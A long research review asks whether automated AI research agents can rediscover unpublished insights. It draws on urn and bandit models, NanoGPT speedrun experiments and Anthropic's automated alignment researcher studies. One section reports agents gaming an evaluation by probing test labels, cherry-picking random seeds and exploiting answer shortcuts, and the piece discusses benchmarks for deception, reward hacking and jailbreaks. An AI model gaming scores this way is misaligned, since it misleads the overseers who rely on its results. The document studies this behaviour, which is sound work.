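David compared the spread of QWERTY to a Pólya urn, a standard model of a self-reinforcing process. The urn contains balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. For research, let each ball be a paper and each colour a research direction. An agent picks a paper at random from the literature and writes another in the same direction.

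Suppose there are nine papers on whether a model's statement is false and one on whether the model would have answered differently if it had expected a check. The first direction then has a 90% share. Suppose also that each new paper joins a direction with probability equal to that direction's current share. A direction with share x of n papers has nx papers, so its expected count after the next paper is nx + x, or x(n + 1). There are then n + 1 papers, so its expected share is still x. The same holds for every later paper, so the first direction's expected share stays at 90% however many papers are added.

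Single runs vary. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the distribution of the final share, which is Beta(9, 1) for a start of nine to one. The first direction ends with more than 90% in about 61% of runs, and the second ends with the majority in one run out of 512. A thousand times as many agents would reach the final share a thousand times sooner, but the odds would be the same.

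The model also shows why it could matter when a paper is written. If the researcher adds one paper to the smaller direction at the start, that direction's expected share rises from 10% to 18% and stays there. If she waits until there are 900 papers against 100, the same paper raises the share from 10% to only 10.09%, an increase about 90 times smaller. Faster agents shorten the early period in which one paper can have a large effect.

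In Friedman's urn, each draw also adds a few balls of the other colour, and the shares always converge to one half, whatever the starting mix. Pemantle notes that this holds even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. But convergence can be very slow: in that example, the urn must grow by a factor of more than 10^150 to halve the shares' distance from one half. If each draw adds nine balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, a large urn must grow about 32-fold.

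### Adding feedback

The agents in a Pólya urn ignore results completely, which no real researcher does. Suppose instead that an agent adds a paper only if its experiment succeeds. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, studied such urns as a way to assign patients to treatments in a clinical trial. If one treatment has better average results, its share converges to 100% with probability one from any nonzero starting numbers.

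The starting number of balls for each direction still affects how long the better one takes to catch up. In the long run, the number of balls for the better direction grows as a power of the number for the worse one, with an exponent equal to the better direction's success rate divided by the worse one's. A calculation that ignores chance gives a rough estimate of how large the literature must become before the better direction catches up, but individual runs would vary widely around that estimate.

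| Success rates, better and worse direction | Papers needed, starting 1 against 9 | Papers needed, starting 2 against 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 31 | 26 |
| 50% and 25% | 162 | 81 |
| 50% and 40% | 118,000 | 7,400 |
| 50% and 45% | 7 billion | 14 million |
| 50% and 50% | never | never |

When feedback separates the directions clearly, the write-up barely reduces the number of papers needed. At 50% and 40%, it reduces that number by a factor of 16, but producing papers faster also helps. Without the write-up, a field that produces a thousand successful papers a year would need 118 years, while agents that produce a million a year would need about six weeks. People who expect easy rediscovery are right about such cases. In the last row, feedback doesn't distinguish the directions, so the process is a Pólya urn again.

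Feedback can also be wrong. The guarantee holds only if the score ranks the options in the same order as their true value. If a benchmark scores the worse direction higher, the urn converges on that direction with equal certainty, and faster agents only speed up the convergence.

### Continuing to explore

In an urn model, the next direction to try is drawn at random, but real agents choose, and they may pick whatever has worked best so far. This kind of choice is usually modeled as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player faces several arms with unknown chances of paying out and has to learn which is best by pulling them. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes how philosophers of science use the bandit problem to model a scientific community's choice between theories.

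Always choosing the option with the best record can fail badly. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example, in which a player has tried each of two options once. If the better option failed and the worse one succeeded, the player will never choose the better one again, because its average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero. With success rates of 50% and 40%, this happens one time in five. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved that the probability of such failures remains substantial even with more initial data. In their model, each agent sees the full history, picks what looks best to it and leaves its result for the next agent, as customers do with online reviews. Automated researchers who share one literature could easily work the same way.

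The remedy is to keep trying the option that looks worse. Suppose agents spend 5% of their tries on it. After 10,000 tries, it would have had about 500, enough to estimate its success rate to within about 4.5 percentage points and reveal a 10-point advantage. This holds whether the literature initially favored the other option by nine to one or ninety to one. Pemantle describes a version in which exploration gradually declines and the average payoff still approaches the best possible. Not every agent has to explore, since Banihashem and colleagues found that a small fraction of optimists, who judge each option by the best value the evidence allows, prevents most of the loss.

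Agents can sometimes do without exploration because results in one direction also tell them about another. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the example of two arms whose success rates add up to a known number, so pulling one arm also measures the other. Some alignment questions may be like this. If probes trained on false statements keep missing a certain kind of lie, the pattern of misses may lead the researcher to the other question. But the same paper shows that in other structures a decoy can trap an agent permanently.

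In all of these models, a searcher can find the better direction only if it is already on the list. An urn that starts with no balls of a given colour never produces one, and a bandit player can't pull an arm that doesn't exist. To find a framing that nobody has recorded, automated researchers would have to invent new directions, and setting aside a percentage of tries for exploration doesn't guarantee that they will. A write-up helps most in this case because it adds the missing direction to the list.

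The dispute therefore depends on how good the agents' feedback is and whether they keep exploring. Making the agents faster doesn't resolve either question. Feedback is fairly good on the researcher's probes but much worse on her framing. Operators can pay for exploration, but they may have to insist on it, because automated researchers in experiments have tended to converge on the dominant literature, and records of past failures have hindered some agents.

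## Experiments that give or withhold the written record

The urn and bandit models can't show how much a record matters to real agents. One way to find out is to give two copies of an agent the same research task, let only one of them read about earlier work, and compare the results. Researchers have run several versions of this experiment since 2025, nearly all on checkable tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model. The results are therefore evidence about the methods, know-how and dead ends in the researcher's folder, but they provide very little evidence about her framing.

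### Hints in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Each record comes with its code and an explanation of what changed, so the competition also provides a list of insights by date. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) turns the first 21 records into 19 tasks, leaving out one record that came purely from a software upgrade. In each task, an agent gets the code of one record and tries to match the speedup of the next.

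Some agents got no help. Others got one or more of three hints about the next record: pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in prose, or a "mini-paper" in the style of a short research article. The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time).

If people cut the training time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent cuts it only to 9, the agent scores 50%. An agent that doesn't change the code scores zero.

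Zhao and colleagues tested four models, each with five search procedures, which differ in how an agent branches out from its earlier attempts and whether it goes back to debug code that crashed. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. With hints, the averages for the five procedures fell in these ranges:

| Hints given | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
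|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose description | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Mini-paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| Pseudocode and prose | 27–38% | 20–28% | 12–24% | 9–30% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

The record at least doubled the best agent's score, but even with a description of the answer, that agent recovered less than half of the speedup. The form of the hint mattered a lot. For o3-mini, the mini-paper helped little, and adding prose to the pseudocode made the results worse. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that with a hint it tried to implement complicated changes and broke the code, whereas without one it often changed almost nothing.

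Documentation could also lower scores. The twelfth record depended on FlexAttention, a software module released in August 2024, possibly after R1 and o3-mini's training data ended. When Zhao and colleagues added an explanation of the module, with examples, to the prompt, R1's score on that task fell from 9% to 7%, and o3-mini's from 10% to 6%.

In a further test, o3-mini had to build each record on its own earlier code instead of the human code. With all the hints, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the human code. Much of its success therefore depended on having working code from the previous step, which is a reason for the researcher to include her code in any write-up.

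### The same speedrun in 2026

These scores are from models of early 2025, and many of the failures were due to bad programming. By March 2026, contributors to the speedrun competition had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) classified the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques a further 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the speedrun another 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, invention accounts for only about a seventh of the progress, so people also got most of their speedup from things that somebody had already written down.

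Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, but they did not differ much from a random sample of recent human ideas. One of the agents, Station, also noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The labelling bug in the researcher's folder also gives no error message, so agents may be better at finding such bugs than one would fear. Nobody outside the team knows how much human direction Station had or how many failed attempts preceded its record.

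Two experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, show more directly what the record contributes. Both used a newer track of the speedrun, where contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights during training) and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could read the competition's public submissions. After about 10,000 runs and about 100 human interventions, the Claude agent reached 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. But when Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, so that the agents couldn't just recombine public methods, neither agent improved on the baseline.

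The agents had access to the record, but neither reliably checked for new submissions during a run. The Claude agent's best recipe included Contra-Muon, a method from a public submission. It found the method only because it had to be restarted and then downloaded the latest submissions. The GPT-5.5 agent took 74 hours to get from one public method to a closely related method that applies much the same normalization at a different point.

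Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested 18 models on the same track with no internet access. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was then 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, which closed 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Each figure is a model's best run, usually out of at least three. Luck affected the results, since two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day.

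This looks like the best evidence so far for cheap rediscovery, because an agent without the record made most of the progress that a whole community had made. But the agents had some help. They knew that a better method existed, and nobody can tell an agent that about an insight that is still missing. Everything that worked also resembled methods already in the literature, and almost every model found the same ones. Prime Intellect had suspected that agents in its earlier experiments focused too much on existing submissions. In a few trial runs, it found that models were slightly more creative without access to papers.

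Much of the better models' lead came from how they handled failure. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of methods after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed methods once the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set one of its records by retuning a setting that had not helped before. A failed experiment is evidence only about the recipe in which it failed, so a note about it in the folder needs to include that recipe.

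Agents made much less progress when they started from the competition's latest work. In a July report, METR (2026) described six runs that began from record 78 on the original track, where the score is training time. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 worth of labour for each further 1% of speed. It then measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which the agent achieves as much as people would with the same money. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, equivalent to a gain of about 1% at most. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR repeated the measurements.

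GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements in METR's runs. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, Opus 4.8 had cut the number of steps by about 8%. The comparison is rough because the two tracks score different things and METR thinks its own setup wasted money on experiments. A likely explanation for the difference is that Prime Intellect's baseline still lacked many published methods, while record 78 already contained most of those that work. If so, agents are now quite good at restoring what a field knows but much slower at adding to it. Rediscovering an unwritten insight could resemble either task, depending on how close the insight is to something published.

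### What papers leave out

Practical know-how is the part of the folder that agents seem most likely to recover unaided, and *The Last Human-Written Paper* has some evidence on how much of it papers leave out. It proposes replacing the research paper with a package for AI agents that holds the claims, the code, the raw results and a log of what failed. To support the proposal, its team used PaperBench, a benchmark for which experts had listed 8,921 requirements that an agent must meet to reproduce 23 machine-learning papers. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these requirements, and 37.3% of those about writing code. Missing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) made up about a quarter of the gaps.

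The team then gave two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 150 reproduction tasks from 15 of these papers. One copy had the paper and its public code, and the other had the new package. The copy with the package scored 64.4% and the other 57.4%, with harder tasks given more weight. The advantage grew from 4.9 percentage points on easy tasks to 8.5 on hard ones. A seven-point gap is small given that papers leave more than half of the requirements incomplete, so the copy with the ordinary materials must have found or worked out much of the missing detail. The test may also overstate the package's advantage, since the team compiled the package partly from the experts' lists of requirements. However, both copies had working material from the original researchers, while an agent without the folder would have none from her.

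In the same work, 21 models attempted RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR. Runs that fell short of a reference score counted as failures, and they accounted for 90.2% of the money spent and 59.2% of the tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text.

The 90.2% doesn't measure how much is wasted when people leave dead ends unrecorded. It comes from AI systems taking a test, with more than 3,000 runs per task on average, and the systems weren't meant to learn from one another. A successful run may also contain many dead ends, and a run with good ideas can still fall short because of a bug or lack of time, so no log could have turned every failure into a success. Estimating the waste from unrecorded human dead ends would require knowing how often other researchers repeat them, which we can't learn from these runs.

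### A log of failed attempts

A smaller experiment in the same work tested directly whether a log of dead ends helps. The team took five of the RE-Bench tasks and again used two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each started from the official solution and had eight hours and up to $50 to improve on it. One agent could read the code and a polished paper that another language model had written about the solution. The other also got a log of failures and partial successes from earlier AI runs. The team removed every attempt that had beaten the official solution, so neither agent could copy a winning answer.

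The agent with the log made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. The difference was largest on a task about generating programs in Rust. The agent with the log had settled on building a library of hand-written Rust code after nine minutes. The other agent spent six hours rewording prompts and noticed the same idea only after 395 minutes. On a task about repairing a damaged model, the log listed trying to recover a scrambled ordering as a dead end. The agent without the log tried this after 19 minutes, gave up, and tried again after 350 minutes, having forgotten that it had already failed.

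The early lead lasted on three tasks. On the other two, the agent without the log finished ahead. One of these was to write a fast program for computing running totals on a graphics chip. The agent with the log adopted the log's recommended way of dividing up the work and stuck with it. The other agent kept redesigning its program. After about 48 minutes, it noticed that the scoring test used only numbers small enough to fit into eight bits, and it began storing them as int8, a compact format that didn't appear in the log. The program then had less data to move, and further changes along this line put the agent ahead.

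The int8 idea depends on the test's inputs, so it is more of a clever shortcut than a discovery about running totals. But the agent found it by looking at the problem afresh, and a long list of suggestions can discourage that. The agent with the log also lost on the task of designing a language model from a restricted set of operations. It spent its time trying one alternative design from the log after another, and none of them beat the simple design that the other agent had been tuning for eight hours.

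The result reversed when the team repeated these two tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model. Lower scores are better, and it scored 0.27 for running totals with the log and 0.64 without it. For the restricted model, it scored 0.73 with the log and 1.03 without it. The team's explanation is that the weaker model would not have thought of anything like the int8 format, so a list of things to try improved on its own ideas. The value of a log would then depend on how much it contains that the reader could not work out alone.

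These results come from very few runs. If the log made no difference, the agent that had it would get an early lead on all five tasks about one time in 32, so the early advantage is probably real. The three-to-two split in final scores is consistent with chance. The reversal with the older model is weak evidence, because it involves only two tasks and identical runs in Prime Intellect's experiments differed widely.

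If the pattern holds, most agents that read the researcher's log will be stronger than the models she worked with, and the log could narrow their search. The team suggests labelling each failure with the model that produced it, which would help an agent decide what to discount. Operators could also give the log to only some agents. On these five tasks, running agents with and without the log and keeping the better result would have given the best score every time, at twice the cost.

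### Models that have read only old text

All of these agents had been trained on an enormous amount of text before the experiment began. AlphaGo Zero was a cleaner test of rediscovery because it was trained without any human games. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to train it from scratch on text from before a certain date and see whether it arrives at something people discovered later. Proposals for an "Einstein test" apply this to physics, for example by testing whether a model trained on nothing from after 1900 could come up with relativity.

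Several such models now exist. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 was trained only on text from before 1900. Talkie, one of the largest, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before about 1930. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), researchers build these models because a modern model told to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably keep it out of its answers, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. An insight that an agent is supposed to rediscover will usually be connected to the question indirectly.

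But the models are weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested a model they had trained, TypewriterLM, and several others on two sets of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
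| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. Some of the shortfall comes from the modern wording and subject matter of the exams, but a small modern model beat all three by a wide margin. Old text is scarce, and much of it contains scanning errors. TypewriterLM's whole collection is about 54 billion tokens, while developers train modern models on trillions. Yakura and colleagues used Talkie for a psychology experiment about how people see the past, and they used short, structured questions partly because Talkie is less coherent than current leading models in long conversations.

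If a model like this fails to find relativity, that is almost no evidence about whether a capable automated researcher could. Such a researcher would have to follow a chain of reasoning for hours, and these models struggle with school science. Nobody can currently build a model that is as capable as Fable 5 but ignorant of the twentieth century, because most of the text that makes models capable is recent.

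Success would be hard to interpret as well, because later knowledge can leak into the models. Talkie can identify the US president in 1936, and another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produces the words "Digitized by Google". Library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes all add modern text to old books. Developers can also introduce modern knowledge when they teach a model to answer questions, since they normally use examples or feedback from a modern model. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by restricting answers to words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of function words. They also measured how likely each model rated descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Models trained on old text rated events after their cutoff as less likely, while a modern model's ratings stayed fairly flat, so the cutoffs mostly work. But a single stray page about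 relativity could spoil an Einstein test.

### Knowledge the models may already have

The speedrun experiments have a worse version of the same problem. Their designers withheld the hints and sometimes the internet, but the withheld methods were public, and models may have learned them in training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, but pointed out that neither R1 nor o3-mini accurately reproduced the human records, so memory can't have helped those models very much. That argument doesn't apply to Fable 5, which closed most of the gap with methods resembling published ones. It may have worked them out, remembered them, or vaguely remembered them and worked out the rest. Prime Intellect notes that its models' training data ended at different times, so some were trained on papers that others weren't.

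METR distinguishes two ways this can happen. A model may have read the competition's own code, or it may know the relevant ideas from the wider machine-learning literature. Starting an agent from the latest record prevents the first problem but not the second. It also leaves no known answer to find, so the experiment measures discovery instead of rediscovery. An older starting point has a known answer to compare with, but the model is more likely to have read it.

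If agents remember insights from training, an experiment can greatly overstate how many they rediscover and understate how much the written record helps. Suppose agents recover 60% of a set of insights without the record and 80% with it, so that the record appears to add 20 percentage points. Now suppose they already remembered half of the set from training. Without the record, they found only another 10% of the set by research, so their real rate of rediscovery is 20% of the insights they didn't know. With the record, they found another 30% of the set, which is 60% of the insights they didn't know. For an insight that is in nobody's training data, the record would therefore add 40 points instead of 20. The 62.7% of findings that Du and Chung's agents recovered may also include some they remembered, because cutting off the web doesn't remove what a model has already read.

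These experiments therefore probably make the contents of the folder look easier to rediscover than they are, and a write-up look less useful than it would be. The size of the error depends on the task. It should be smaller for the log of failures, since a model is less likely to have absorbed transcripts of old test runs than to have absorbed a popular training method. The FlexAttention result also suggests that a record can fail to help even when the model may lack the knowledge, at least with models as weak as those of early 2025.

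A clean test needs an insight that is known but unpublished, and the researcher has a folder full of them. She could give agents the questions that her experiments answered, withhold the folder, and compare their findings with hers. She would have to run the test before publishing, because newer models might be trained on her answers.

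## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Nobody appears to have tested this question directly. The closest evidence from alignment research comes from two Anthropic experiments, published in April and August 2026. In both, teams of agents worked on real alignment problems, and some teams got research guidance from people while others got none. Guidance helped a great deal in the April experiment but made no measurable difference in the August one. The results differ partly because the agents got different kinds of guidance and partly because they had already read different material.

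### Weak-to-strong supervision

The April experiment concerns how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a stand-in for this problem, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a larger, more capable model learns from those labels. The problem is to train the larger model to use its greater ability and not just copy the small model's mistakes.

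The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

(larger model's accuracy with the teacher's labels − teacher's accuracy) / (larger model's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the larger model would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets it to 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

On the main task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took about 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model time, or $22 per agent-hour. That is less than the $30,000 assumed earlier for the researcher's write-up, but it excludes the authors' own time, including a lot of work building test sets that the agents couldn't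 easily exploit.

### Different starting points

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the directed team started with a different research direction, while the undirected team got none. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the experimenters assigned the directions and deliberately kept them vague. For example, they suggested that one agent use interpretability tools and that another think about reweighting the training data. Clark (2026) quotes a third direction in full in the AI newsletter *Import AI 454*: "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation".

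The directed team improved faster and finished higher. According to Anthropic, the undirected team still reached almost three times the human score, which would be a little under 0.69. The directed team closed most of the gap that remained.

To see why, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or combining several models. They then measured idea diversity as Shannon entropy:

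H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.2 bits. If seven of them work on one family and the other two on one each, the figure is about 1 bit, and if all nine work on the same family, it is zero. The undirected team soon concentrated on a few families, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The directed team stayed spread out.

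In the urn model, a research direction gets its early lead from the existing literature or from chance. Among nine copies of one model, a direction can take an early lead without either, because the copies have the same first preferences. Starting them in different directions is an easy remedy, since each direction took about one line to write. The researcher's question about whether a model would have answered differently if it had expected a check would also fit in one line.

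But the April directions named approaches that were already in the literature, so the comparison shows the value of spreading agents out, not the value of telling them something unrecorded. Each condition also had only one team, whose agents read one another's findings. They therefore don't count as nine separate trials, and some of the difference could be luck.

### Specific ideas and shared findings

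While developing the system, Wen and colleagues also tried giving agents specific research ideas instead of vague directions, and the results were much worse. The ideas were again mostly about self-training. Many seemed sound but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them kept using computing power on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have switched to something else.

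This seems to count against detailed write-ups, but Claude wrote the specific ideas and people gave the vague directions, so the difference could reflect who gave the guidance as well as how specific it was. The comparison also comes from development runs that the authors never validated at full scale. In the same runs, a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing did worse than no workflow, because it made agents run full experiments before they had done a quick test of the assumption behind an idea.

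The development runs also provide some evidence on how to store a record. They compared three ways for agents to share findings: a database with keyword search, a more elaborate search service, and a copy of everything in each agent's own workspace. The local copy worked best. With the search tools, agents found what they were looking for, but with a local copy they could browse and come across things they wouldn't have known to look for. An agent might learn of the researcher's labelling bug this way if the folder were in its workspace.

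Agents succeeded in many directions that the authors had expected to fail. If the authors had given the agents those expectations as written advice, the agents might have skipped those directions. Researchers who record dead ends should therefore mark which approaches somebody tried and which somebody only doubted. The authors favour fuller records, and point out that automated researchers log every negative result by default.

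### Whether the April methods carry over

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Another was to train the same method with many random seeds and keep the run that scored highest by chance. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but a score is a weaker test when agents can query it without limit than when they see it only once.

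Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. They also applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect it didn't help more because they tried only one simple way of reading the larger model's preferences. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of several good ones, with an original PGR of 0.78.

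The mathematics result suggests that the best method was more than a trick, but the authors found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data. A rise in the score can therefore overstate how much general insight the agents have found.

### Ten measurable alignment failures

In the August experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. They include deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). For each failure, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to retrain a small open model. Four other agents first surveyed the literature for them. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could read one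 another's results on a forum and a leaderboard.

On each of three to five benchmarks, a method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these results. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90% of the gap on one and 40% on the other scores 60%, the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, while a method that closes 90% on one and nothing on the other scores zero. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

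The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. On all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than April's production trial, although the comparison uses the same audit that the agent was optimising for.

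For comparison with the agents, 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average contributed 30 ideas. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9 hours). Their first method beat the human ideas on reward hacking, but they needed 14.5 hours on jailbreaks. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

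An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. The $4 excludes training hardware, so it isn't comparable with April's $22.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison between agents and human researchers as a direct contest. The human researchers had to submit an idea without running or revising it, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. Inflation of that size can't explain the result on jailbreaks, where the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%.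 The difference was smaller on sycophancy, where the agents closed 26% and the best human idea closed 12%.

The agents' margin over people on deception depends on how it is measured. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the paper released under a narrower title, describes the human methods as "one-shot" in its abstract.

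On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method shared a core mechanism, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. The agents had not seen the human proposal, so they independently rediscovered an unpublished human idea. But both write-ups cite the same earlier paper on this kind of training, so the idea was already close to published work.

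### Runs that began with a human idea

The authors then tested whether a human idea makes a good starting point. They gave each of 30 new runs one of the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs on the same failures in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents with a human idea had to implement it faithfully before improving on it, but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores.

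April's success with different starting points might suggest that agents do better with several ideas than with one. To test this on jailbreaks, the authors ran three kinds of team seven times each. One kind got no human idea, one got a single idea for all five agents, and one got a different idea for each agent. The teams without ideas finished slightly ahead, though the differences were within the margin of error. Teams with five ideas started out more diverse than teams with one, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the diversity when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family.

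People who would leave the folder alone can cite this result. Experienced people supplied detailed proposals for the problems the agents were working on, and the agents did just as well without them. But Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison "does not test whether human ideas help". Both groups of agents had read the same literature survey, which consists largely of human ideas, and the experiment varied only who chose the starting point.

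The human proposals were also fairly conventional. They had to cite earlier work, and a second expert checked how well they were grounded in it. AI judges rated their novelty at 36 out of 100 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods. A proposal of this kind mostly contains what an agent could have worked out from the survey. It also has no results, because nobody has tested it, whereas the folder holds a year of results, including failures.

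Even the runs without a human idea had some human guidance. The agents' briefing defined the failure, named the benchmarks, and gave a one-line hint on how to improve each score. One hint in the hallucination briefing was to answer using only what the passage states.

### How the literature steered the agents

The same study contains evidence for the opposing view. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one published approach. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The study attributes this to the dominant literature. On two other failures, though, the agents switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it scored better.

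It is less clear whether this concentration did any harm. How widely a team spread its ideas didn't correlate with its score. Averaged over the ten failures, the teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, when their ideas were only slightly more diverse than later. That could mean that early exploration produced most of the gains, or that the easy gains came first.

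The authors also removed parts of the system one at a time and had new teams work on sycophancy:

| What the agents had | Gap closed after 150 methods |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No shared forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| Literature survey, no internet | 29.4% |
| Neither literature survey nor internet | 20.7% |

Without internet access, the survey seems to add nearly nine points. But the agents with both the survey and the internet scored six points lower than those with the survey alone, and there is no obvious reason why the internet would hurt that much. Each figure comes from a single run, and the authors found that repeated runs of the same setup differ by more than these gaps. The table is therefore only weak evidence that the survey helped. It also can't show what happens without any written record, because the agents kept everything Claude had learned in training.

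Limiting which training techniques the agents could use had a larger effect. In another set of runs on sycophancy, agents that could only train the model to imitate example answers closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they could create any examples they liked. When the authors also allowed self-distillation, which trains a model to match the output probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself, the result rose to 18.7%. Agents with no restrictions closed 26.4%. The imitation-only agents had proposed more methods than any other team, so extra attempts didn't make up for the missing technique.

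These are also single runs, but the differences are much larger. They illustrate how much worse results can be when an option is missing, as in a bandit problem that leaves out the best arm. They don't show how often an option would stay missing, because a rule stopped these agents from using the technique, and agents that hadn't heard of it might have invented it.

Pushing agents away from the literature had mixed results. In two further runs, the agents could train only methods that an AI judge with web search rated sufficiently surprising. On the benchmarks, the winning method was better than the usual one for sycophancy and about as good for power seeking. The authors then used Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour from another in conversation. In this audit, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the novel method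 for sycophancy was worse than the usual one and barely improved on the untrained model.

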